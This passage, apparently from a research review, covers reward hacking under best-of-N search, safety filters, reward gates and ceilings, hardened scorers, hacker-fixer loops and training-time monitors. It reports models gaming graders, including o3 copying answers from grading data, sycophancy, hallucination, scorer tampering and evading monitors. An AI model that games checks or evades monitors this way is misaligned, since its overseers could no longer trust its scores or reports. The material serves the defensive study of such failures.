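In a simulated problem, 39% of drafts were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe but accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. Among accepted drafts, the true reward was 0.8 for safe ones and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The ranking score was the true reward plus normal noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe drafts and 1.0 for unsafe ones, so unsafe drafts scored lower on average but their scores varied much more.

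With one draft, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe, close to the 2.5% that the class sizes imply. With 8,192 drafts, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from about 0.786 to 0.200. When the answer was picked at random from the accepted drafts, the unsafe rate stayed near its starting value regardless of the number of drafts.

The lower bound comes close to this result. About one draft in 2.5 million is a safe accepted answer that scores above t = 1.75, compared with one in 1,650 for unsafe accepted answers. The expected numbers among 8,192 drafts are therefore 0.003 safe answers and 5 unsafe ones above that level, so the chance of choosing an unsafe answer is at least 99%.

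Wachi and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. When they gave both classes the same noise of 0.2, the rate of unsafe choices fell to zero by 32 drafts. When they gave the unsafe class noise of 0.6, the rate reached 0.697 at 8,192 drafts. When they removed the unsafe answers that passed the filter, the rate was zero at every number of drafts. A large number of drafts therefore does damage only if some unsafe answers pass the filter and score high enough to be chosen.

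### Two ranking models, opposite results

The language-model experiment used the harmful requests, the Llama Guard 3 filter (b = 0.95) and the HarmBench safety labels described earlier. For each of the 714 test and 179 validation prompts, the researchers sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba. They used Beaver, a reward model from Peking University, to rank the responses the filter accepted. To get results for smaller N, they took the first N responses in each of 100 random orderings.

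The share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. This time the share fell to 6.8%.

They traced the difference by splitting unsafe choices into two kinds. In unsafe-only exposure, every draft the filter accepts is unsafe, so any way of choosing among them returns an unsafe answer. In a competitive win, the filter accepts both safe and unsafe drafts, and an unsafe one scores highest. With a single draft, only unsafe-only exposure is possible. The table also includes a run with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma.

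| Filter and ranking model | Unsafe choices, N = 1 | Unsafe choices, N = 256 | Unsafe-only, N = 256 | Competitive wins, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Unsafe-only exposure and competitive wins add up to the total, apart from rounding. Unsafe-only exposure shrinks as N grows, because with more drafts the filter nearly always accepts at least one safe answer. Ranking cannot affect it, so it is the same for Beaver and Skywork, and the two differ only in competitive wins. Among the accepted responses, Beaver's highest scores went disproportionately to unsafe ones, while Skywork's went to safe ones. One possible reason is that a model that mainly rewards helpfulness may score an answer that carries out a harmful request above one that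 declines it, but the paper did not test this.

The percentages leave out cases in which the filter rejected every draft, which complicates comparisons across N. ShieldGemma rejected every draft 14% of the time when N was 1, but only 1.3% of the time when N was 256. A larger N therefore adds prompts for which the filter rejects almost everything, and the few responses it accepts for them may be unusually bad. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes a similar effect in programming, where a few attempts solve the easy tasks and wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests on the hard ones that remain. Comparing against the random pick controls for this, because it comes from the same accepted drafts for the same prompts. With Beaver, the gap between top-score selection and the random pick widened as N grew, so the changing mix of prompts cannot explain all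 of the rise.

The evidence from ShieldGemma is weaker. Its threshold of 0.8176 was set to match Llama Guard's acceptance rate on the validation prompts. The total rose by only 2.7 percentage points. The standard errors on the two rates were 1.0 and 1.3 points, and none was reported for the difference. The shift from one kind of unsafe choice to the other is much clearer. When ShieldGemma had accepted both safe and unsafe responses, an unsafe one had the highest score 35% of the time.

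Search with Beaver also made answers worse according to ratings from a separate judge, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, which scored answers from 0 to 1, with 0 for anything unsafe or useless. As N grew, the chosen answers got higher scores from Beaver and lower ones from this judge. Skywork's better result may not hold for larger searches, because 256 responses per prompt give little information about scores that appear once in 10,000.

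### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer drafts. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item. They prove that, under their assumptions, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. If it rises and then falls, the best N is at the peak, which they call the hacking threshold. Finding it requires examples for which the true reward is known.

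N is a crude control, though, because lowering it reduces one kind of loss and increases another. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward that best-of-N loses through imperfect scores by two terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because a good answer is more likely to appear among more drafts. The other grows in proportion to √N, because with more drafts it is also more likely that one is chosen for a mistakenly high score. The paper proposes drawing as many drafts as the budget allows and separately limiting how strongly the choice favours high scores.

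Wachi and colleagues apply this idea to the accepted set. Their baseline is the accepted reference distribution, which is what one gets by drawing answers until one passes the filter. Let κ be its unsafe share, the contamination. For each accepted answer y, let w(y) be the probability that the system returns y divided by the probability of y under the reference distribution. The coverage coefficient is the average of w² over the reference distribution:

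C = average of w(y)² = 1 + χ²

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. C is 1 if the system copies the reference distribution, and it grows as the system concentrates on fewer answers. For any way of choosing among accepted answers,

|P(unsafe choice) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average of w is 1, so its standard deviation is √(C − 1). Whether an answer is unsafe is a yes-or-no variable with standard deviation √(κ(1 − κ)). The change in the unsafe share is the covariance of the two, so it is at most the product of their standard deviations.

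With the contamination of 1.2% from the invented counts, the bound works out as follows:

| Coverage coefficient C | Highest possible rate of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 1.1 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 11.8% |
| 128 (best of 256 accepted drafts) | no useful limit |

The last row holds because picking the best of N accepted drafts gives C = N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, when no scores are tied. For a fixed C, the bound does not depend on N.

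The filter's accuracy in turn limits κ. The filter's error is at least b on every draft it falsely accepts, so κ is at most e²/(b²q), where e is the filter's root-mean-square error and q is the share of drafts it accepts. A stricter threshold raises b but lowers q, so it does not always lower this limit.

### Constrained pessimistic sampling

The method that Wachi and colleagues tested is called constrained pessimistic sampling. It adapts the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, which had no safety filter, and chooses answers so as to maximise

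average ranking score − (β/2) × (C − 1)

where β sets the price of concentration. In practice, the system draws N drafts, keeps the accepted ones and clips their ranking scores to a fixed range, which puts a ceiling on how much any one score can count. It then gives each accepted draft the weight

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where r is the clipped score and λ a number chosen so that the weights average 1. Finally, it picks a draft at random in proportion to the weights. Four accepted drafts with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would have these chances of selection:

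| β | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 8% | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

A small β reproduces best-of-N, and a large β is close to picking at random. Wachi and colleagues proved that C is at most 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the clipping range. Together with the coverage bound, this bound limits the rate of unsafe choices for every N.

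In the toy problem with β = 1, the rate stayed between 0.015 and 0.024 for every number of drafts N up to 8,192, and the average true reward stayed near 0.79. At N = 8,192, lowering β to 0.1 raised the rate to 0.042, and lowering it to 0.02 raised the rate to 0.152. The true reward was highest for β between about 0.5 and 1. The guarantee is much weaker than these results, since with a clipping range of 4 and contamination of 1 in 40 it only ensures a rate below 0.34. A developer who needs a low rate would therefore still have to measure it.

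More common penalties use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Its optimal weights grow exponentially with the score, so a few extreme scores can dominate the choice, whereas the chi-squared weights grow only linearly. According to Huang and colleagues, this also means that the KL version can need exponentially more samples. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related result for training. When the errors of a reward model have a heavy upper tail, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being any more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, so the result is more relevant to possible future rewards than to existing ones.

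Random noise can limit concentration too. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026) added noise to every score before picking the highest, to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With the type of noise they chose, the selection approaches the KL-penalised choice as the number of drafts grows. If the reward errors are normally distributed, the average error of the selected answer then stays bounded, whereas under plain best-of-N it keeps growing.

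### Why the remedy did worse with Skywork

Limiting concentration cannot remove contamination, because the method has no information about which accepted answers are unsafe. Even with C = 1, the system returns unsafe answers at the rate κ. In the language-model experiment, 9.1% of single accepted drafts were unsafe. Lowering this rate requires a better filter or a model that writes fewer unsafe drafts.

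With Skywork as the ranking model and 256 drafts, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N. This can happen because the bound limits the distance from κ in both directions, so a system that stays close to the reference distribution cannot become much more dangerous or much safer than a random pick. Skywork ranked safe responses highest, and plain best-of-N selected the top-ranked response. The pessimistic method sometimes selected lower-ranked responses, more of which were unsafe.

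Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in school mathematics, without a safety filter. They drew up to 8,192 answers per question from the language model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while their pessimistic method barely changed it (+0.9%). With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. They picked the best β for each comparison, which favours their method.

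The pessimistic method is therefore best seen as protection against a bad ranking model. It gives somewhat worse results when the ranking model is good, and the developer may not know in advance whether it is. Labelled validation prompts can help the developer find out, but 179 prompts leave wide confidence bounds on the rate of any rare failure.

Another option is to drop the hard filter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) combines a learned safety cost with the ranking score and fits the weight of the cost on a small calibration set. Safety then still affects the choice among answers that would all have passed a hard filter. However, the search now also favours answers whose safety cost the model underestimates.

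### Search that learns from its own scores

These theorems all assume that the drafts are independent and that the system filters and ranks them only once. They do not cover tree search, self-refinement or planning by agents, where earlier scores influence which candidates come next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they did not study these methods.

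Work on mathematical reasoning gives some support to the suspicion. In guided search, a model scores each partial solution, and the system continues only from the best ones. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses the version that keeps a single partial solution. At each step, the search may choose a dead end because its score is too high, and it cannot then recover. The chance of finishing on a workable path is therefore at most the product of the chances of staying on one at each step. If at least 5% of the remaining searches failed at each step, at most 36% would survive 20 steps. Keeping several partial solutions helps, because the search fails only if all of them are dead ends.

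Their analysis assumes independent, normally distributed noise, but experimental results are consistent with it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that guided search does better than independent sampling when there are few samples, but worse when there are many. Both works measure correct answers, so it remains untested whether unsafe answers build up in the same way.

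*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a security example in which a language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model that does the work. In one variant, the rewriting model could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new version that passed at least as many functional tests as before. On the 30 coding tasks used for the search, the final version scored 100% for code that both worked and blocked attacks, up from 46.7% for the original harness. But when the researchers inspected the code it produced, they found that it was not secure.

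Tampering cannot explain the perfect score, because the evaluations ran in isolated containers and the researchers restored the scoring files after every rewrite. They attribute the score to accepting new versions based on the same tasks that the search was optimising. The scores came from real tests and real attacks, not a learned filter, so the division into A and B would not have predicted this failure even if the candidates had been independent.

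## Boundary checks, score ceilings and protected scorers

Constrained pessimistic sampling limits how hard a system searches for high scores. A developer can instead change how outputs are rewarded. Boundary checks remove credit from outputs that cross a limit, and score ceilings give no extra credit for scoring above a chosen level. Protected scorers keep a system from interfering with its own measurement.

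### Gates and penalties

Boundary checks differ in what a violation costs and in where the limit lies:

| Design | How it works | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | A violation sets the whole score to zero | It gives no guidance when almost every output fails |
| Penalty | A violation costs points | A large enough gain elsewhere pays for the violation |
| Safety margin | The limit is stricter than the real requirement | Among many candidates, one may have an error larger than the margin |

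Suppose an honest solution scores 0.7 and breaking a rule raises the score to 0.9. With a penalty of 0.1, the rule-breaking solution still wins with 0.8. A penalty of 0.3 lowers it to 0.6, but a violation that gained more than 0.3 would still beat the honest solution. A gate sets the rule-breaking solution's score to 0, however much the violation gained.

*TEMPO* (2026) makes this argument for any finite penalty weight. It concerns backtesting, in which a language model must predict past events without using later information. Training scores the answers in groups, and a single leak switches the whole group from the performance reward to a lower one. If each answer leaks with probability q, a group of G answers keeps the performance reward with probability (1 − q)^G, which is 44% for q = 5% and G = 16. An answer that leaks is never rewarded for accuracy if the check detects the leak.

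The same problem occurs in practice. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* is a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. It warns that the search may score higher by ignoring a constraint than by respecting it. The guide recommends a much larger penalty weight and, if that fails, telling the model that solutions that break the constraint are invalid. The model may not follow that instruction, whereas a gate would enforce the rule.

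Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, use a gate in a benchmark of long programming tasks. When a step asks an agent to speed up a software library, the reward is

r = c × v

where c is 1 if the library's outputs pass the correctness tests and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. Each is otherwise 0, so no amount of speed makes up for a wrong output. The gates in the PDM score work the same way. A gate does nothing about flaws in the other terms, though. The speedup here is a geometric mean over several functions, with any value below 1 raised to 1. If one of four functions becomes 16 times faster, two stay the same and one takes twice as long, the measured speedup is 2, although the true geometric mean is 1.68.

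Gates have also stopped gaming during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, describes an agent that earned extra reward for desirable behaviours and could collect it even as its answers got worse. The gaming stopped once the agent received the extra reward only when its answer was at least partly correct.

*H²R* (2026) compared a hard gate with a soft gate and no gate while training a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the hard gate, a correct answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning process, and a wrong answer earned nothing. With the other two, wrong answers could also earn credit for their reasoning process.

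| | Hard gate | Soft gate | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.65% | 41.30% | 39.13% |
| Wrong answers with a high process score | 0.0% | 18.7% | 34.2% |

These numbers are weaker evidence for the hard gate than they seem. The accuracies equal 21, 19 and 18 out of 46, so the test set may have been as small as 46 problems, with the versions differing by two or three. The exact zero may also partly reflect how the researchers counted, since a wrong answer cannot gain from its process score under a hard gate.

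If no attempt passes a gate, the model gets no reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* reports that its gate worked because partial credit let a meaningful share of attempts pass. For harder tasks, it recommends starting from a model already trained on examples, giving partial credit, or beginning with easier problems. *Multi-step SWE* shows how few attempts may pass a strict gate. It counts a task as solved only if the agent passes every one of its 5 to 15 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but solved 18.5% of the tasks, and Grok 4.7 passed 13.9% but solved 1.4%. If Grok 4.7 were trained on whole-task success alone, about 99 in 100 attempts would get no reward.

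A system can avoid penalties by doing nothing. In a controlled comparison in *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty with no task reward reduced task success to zero in every run. The paper therefore recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal, penalising actions but never omissions, and pairing each penalty with credit for meeting the requirement.

### Safety margins

Gates and penalties both rely on a measurement, so a candidate just short of the requirement may pass because of measurement error. A safety margin makes this less likely. Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 m from people, and the errors in its distance estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the check requires an estimated distance of at least 2.23 m, the 0.23 m margin covers 99% of errors, so a path whose true distance is just under 2 m passes only 1% of the time.

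This protection weakens when the system proposes many paths. If 100 candidates all fall just short and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

The chance that at least one candidate's error exceeds the margin is 10% for 10 candidates and over 99.99% for 1,000. To keep that chance at 1% for 100 candidates, the margin has to cover 99.99% of errors, which means widening it from 0.23 m to 0.37 m.

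The wider margin is practical here only because large errors are rare under a normal distribution. If they are more common, the margin may have to be many times wider, and a developer would need tens of thousands of measurements to find out how wide. The example is also a worst case, since most candidates would not lie exactly at the limit. If all the candidates share one error, such as from a badly calibrated sensor, the chance of any failure falls back to 1%, but when a failure does happen, every candidate passes at once.

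A margin also rejects some safe candidates. A path whose true distance is 2.23 m fails the stricter check half the time. No margin helps against a system that can tamper with the sensor, because the system can shift the reading by any amount.

### Proxy points

The simplest score ceiling replaces the score r with min(r, c), so any score above c counts as c. Constrained pessimistic sampling clips its ranking scores this way. Setting c well requires knowing the point beyond which a higher score no longer indicates higher quality. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this the proxy point.

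The researchers studied GPT-2, an early language model, as it learned to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality in place of human judgement. To find the proxy points, they trained models on one reward at a time, with nothing to keep them close to the original model, and plotted quality against reward. Quality rose at first and then fell, and the proxy point was the reward at which quality peaked. Because the two rewards were correlated, the researchers also fitted a surface showing how quality varied with both. The surface peaked at different reward values, and ceilings based on that peak worked better than those found separately.

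Their most successful method then kept the model as close as possible to the original while holding each average reward at its proxy point. The weight on a reward rose when its average was below that point and fell when it was above it. The weight could become negative, so that training pushed the reward back down. The method produced better text than fixed weights did and was more stable when training lasted three times as long.

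Moskovitz and colleagues also tried lowering and raising both targets by 10%. With the lower targets, quality rose faster at first, because the model met them sooner and could return to staying close to the original, but it levelled off lower. A ceiling that is too low therefore gives up improvement that the reward could still have measured correctly. Quality also suffered with the higher targets, because training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

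Locating the points took ten training runs. Another version needed only one run, in which it tried sets of targets and moved towards those that gave better text, but it sometimes settled on a combination that was only locally optimal. In both versions, the developer needs some access to the true criterion. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) located the proxy point of a reward model several times and used the most conservative result, in effect adding a safety margin to the ceiling. The ceiling applies only to the average reward, so individual answers can still score far above the proxy point.

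### Bounded and saturating rewards

A ceiling can apply to every answer and take effect gradually. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a training reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method compares the score r of an answer with the score r_ref of an answer to the same prompt from the starting model:

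training reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. A lead of one point raises this to 0.73, but increasing the lead from four points to five adds only 0.011. The formula gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference.

The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts. Gaming fell when they lowered a hard ceiling on the reward or strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then compared several ways of transforming the reward, each after one pass through the data. The win rate is the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which the judge, a language model called DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

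| Training reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Saturating formula | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping bounds the reward but still failed completely, probably because its limits follow the running average and so rise with the scores. Rescaling did well for one pass, but its win rate declined during a second, while the saturating formula's win rate stayed high.

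The contrast with the unchanged score is so large partly because the table shows the end of training, after the model trained on that score had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint saved during training. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so a developer who measures quality only occasionally is less likely to stop training too late.

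The saturating formula slows gaming but does not always prevent it. The reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, a lead of 1.4 points, yet the formula still rewards increases from 0.8 to 1. With the larger model Llama3.1-8B and the training method GRPO, the win rate under the unchanged score fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the score kept rising. Under the saturating formula, the win rate fell less, ending near 0.62. GRPO compares the answers within a group and divides the differences by their standard deviation, which can restore differences that the formula had compressed. The ceiling brought no gain when training with the unchanged score went well, as with Qwen3-4B, which reached a win rate of 0.84 with the unchanged score and 0.81 with the saturating one.

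Fu and colleagues think that much of the benefit comes from a steadier critic. The critic is a model that some training methods use to predict future reward, and large rewards can destabilise it. They prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is as high as a million, so their measurements of the critic are better evidence than the theorem.

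### Isolation, repeated runs and invariants

Gates and ceilings do not protect against a system that falsifies the measurement they act on. A protected scorer restricts how the system's output can affect the scoring. The simplest protection is to make the tests read-only, which prevents an agent from editing them. The agent can still read the tests and write a program that only reproduces the expected answers.

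Zeng, Liu and Lin score each step in a separate environment. The scorer rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the file that records the reward. It stops all the agent's processes before computing the reward. It counts a failed build, a missing test or a timeout as a failure, so the agent gains nothing by disrupting the tests.

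Google Cloud recommends running a program twice on the same input and requiring identical outputs, which exposes programs that rely on chance. A program that returns stored answers would also pass this check, because its answers are the same every time. When Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own scorer, a program that reused stored outputs appeared 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The scorer now changes the inputs slightly on every timed call.

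Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, so that a program's score is reproducible and doesn't depend on luck. But a system that learns which inputs a fixed seed produces can prepare for them. To address this, the guide recommends testing the winning programs afterwards on data that the search never used.

An invariant is a property that every valid solution must have. AlphaEvolve's users can check that code outside the permitted region is unchanged and that a program doesn't finish implausibly fast. In *Multi-step SWE*, the tests for a programming-language interpreter include programs that must stop with an error, so an interpreter that never reports errors cannot pass. Each new step also includes tests that the previous step's code fails, so leaving the code unchanged earns nothing. A solution may satisfy every invariant and still be wrong, and an invariant that the designer has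 misjudged will reject good work.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much such protection helps. The benchmark gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In the ordinary version, the grading scripts and related data were stored with the task files, as in many public benchmarks. The protected version added four measures. Automatic rules searched the logs for exploits, and a grader outside the agent's environment recomputed the correct results.

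Protection cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points for the reduction. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance. Thaman also tested each measure alone:

| Measure | Runs with an exploit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Randomised file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% | 20% |
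| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 32% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% | 37% |
| Protected grader with strict output rules | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

If each measure independently removed its own share of exploits, 1.3% of runs would still contain one. With the measures combined, the actual figure was slightly lower, which supports Thaman's view that they cover different exploits.

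Many models could probably do the work without the shortcut, since the success rate held steady once it was gone. In one task, OpenAI's o3 copied answers from grading data it found in its workspace. With that data removed, o3 solved the task properly.

The 0.8% figure includes only exploits that the rules recognise. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder versions of the tasks, including two Claude models that rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Protection against the shortcuts that models take today may therefore not be enough when solving a task honestly takes longer.

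### Hacker-fixer loops

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, let language models find and repair a scorer's weaknesses, whereas Thaman's measures came from a fixed list. A hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task, and a fixer changes the scorer to block any exploit found. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

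The hacker could read the scorer's code, which was meant to compensate for using a weaker model than future attackers might. Repairs were also shared across tasks with similar scorers.

Many scorers need repair. Zhong and colleagues had three leading models attack 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the scorers, and found 323 of the tasks (16%) exploitable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), reports 409 of 1,860 (22%). Both papers report 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted the tasks.

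Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the result against stronger models that had taken no part in it. On KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-processor programs, they tested one task whose scorer is the same as that of the others:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks based on published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
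| Claude Opus 4.7, attacks without hints | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest solutions accepted | 98% | 98% |

The last row depends on an extra step, because the final scorer at first rejected every honest solution and the researchers had to ask the fixer to relax its checks. To save computing time, the KernelBench loop had used a single reference solution in place of a solver. That solution never used the standard way of submitting a custom program, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method. Relaxing the checks was safe for the final scorer, but doing the same to the scorer from after five rounds raised the success rate of Gemini's unhinted attacks from 0% to 61%.

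The researchers also collected the attacks once, in advance, and scored the same submissions against every version of the scorer, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs.

Results on Terminal Bench, whose tasks are more varied, were weaker. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39.2% to 16.7% after the repairs, and that of attacks based on published exploits fell from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though this loop included a solver. One honest success shows that a task is still solvable, but the scorer may still reject other good solutions. In a task about repairing a statistical program, for example, a new test rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different objective.

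The follow-up added two safeguards. It isolated the scorer before the loop began, and each repair also had to pass a review and accept a stored collection of honest solutions. The researchers ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and tested stronger models at each stage. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5:

| | Original | Scorer isolated | After the loop |
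|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks based on published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with access to the scorer's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation provided most of the protection against published exploits, but almost none against an attacker who could read the scorer's code. It could not stop tampering with files that the scorer accepted. In one task, the scorer ran in a separate environment but copied the agent's whole working folder, including tests that the agent could replace. The loop limited the copying to a single file and then closed a series of further gaps, each of which the hacker found only after the previous repair.

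Further rounds helped less and less. Against Opus 5 with access to the code, the rate of successful attacks fell to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Leaving out all the checks on repairs lowered the final rate to 57.5%, but honest success fell to 71.2%.

On KernelBench, the repaired scorers again stopped every attack by Opus 5 when it had no access to their code, but 81.1% of attacks still succeeded when it did. The protection on this benchmark therefore depends on the attacker not knowing the checks. A developer who publishes a scorer cannot keep the checks secret, and a model may learn much about them over thousands of training attempts.

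Some tasks cannot be fixed by any number of repair rounds. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that the contents cannot be recovered. Within the test environment, no check on the final state can distinguish this from an ordinary deletion, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different testing environment.

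## Monitors that penalise gaming during training

Hardening a scorer blocks the exploits that a developer or an automated search has already found. A model may find others in the many thousands of attempts it makes during training, so a developer can also check its answers as they come in. A monitor scores each answer, and a threshold determines whether the answer is flagged. Training then either subtracts a penalty from the flagged answer's reward or drops the answer so that the model does not learn from it.

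Most such monitors are activation probes or language-model judges. An activation probe is a small classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A judge is a second language model that is given the answer and instructions describing gaming, and scores the answer. Both are themselves safety metrics. Once the monitor's output affects the reward, the model can get a higher reward by gaming less or by writing gamed answers that the monitor fails to detect.

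### Three environments with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested such monitors on the small language model Qwen3-4B. They built three training environments:

| Environment | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | The answer can replace the function that runs the tests |
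| Medical questions | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Each patient suggests a diagnosis, and half of the suggestions are wrong |
| Short biographies | Number of facts, share of facts that are correct, and writing quality | The number of facts counts double |

The model learned to game the reward in all three environments, although none of the prompts asked it to. Gaming took the form of sycophancy (agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion) in the medical environment and hallucination in the biographies. Without a monitor, the model's score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96 during training, while the share of correct facts fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

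Wong and colleagues trained the model ten times under each condition, with a different random seed each time. The seed mainly changed the order of the training problems, but runs with the same monitor could still differ in whether gaming took over. The team counted a programming run as gamed if gamed answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its original level.

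They trained the probes on existing collections of deceptive, sycophantic or hallucinated text, since a developer may not know the loophole in advance. The judge was the much larger Qwen3-235B, and its instructions described gaming in general without mentioning the loophole. They set the thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. The programming probe's validation data came from other tasks, and its false-alarm rate was higher in the programming environment, where it flagged 9.6% of honest answers and 51% of gamed ones. The judge flagged 3.5% of honest answers and 67% of gamed ones.

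### Accuracy before training

Most programming runs still ended in gaming when either monitor was used as a penalty. A model trained with the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, only slightly more than before training and far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. A model trained with the probe performed slightly worse than before training.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success. Of the four judges that Wong and colleagues compared, GLM 5.1 started with the lowest accuracy, 85.2%, compared with 85.7% for Qwen3-235B. But GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training, and models trained under it solved 19.4% of the test problems. More capable judges were generally more robust, although four judges are too few to establish a pattern. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

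The researchers also simulated monitors that were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate by randomly flipping some of the true labels. A model cannot learn to exploit these errors because they follow no pattern. The 90% and 70% versions matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing gaming and at preserving performance.

Part of the explanation lies in what each kind of answer earns on average. A gamed answer in the programming environment earns 3.5 points and loses 3 if the monitor flags it. If r is the monitor's recall, f its false-alarm rate and s the share of problems the model can solve, then

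gamed answer: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

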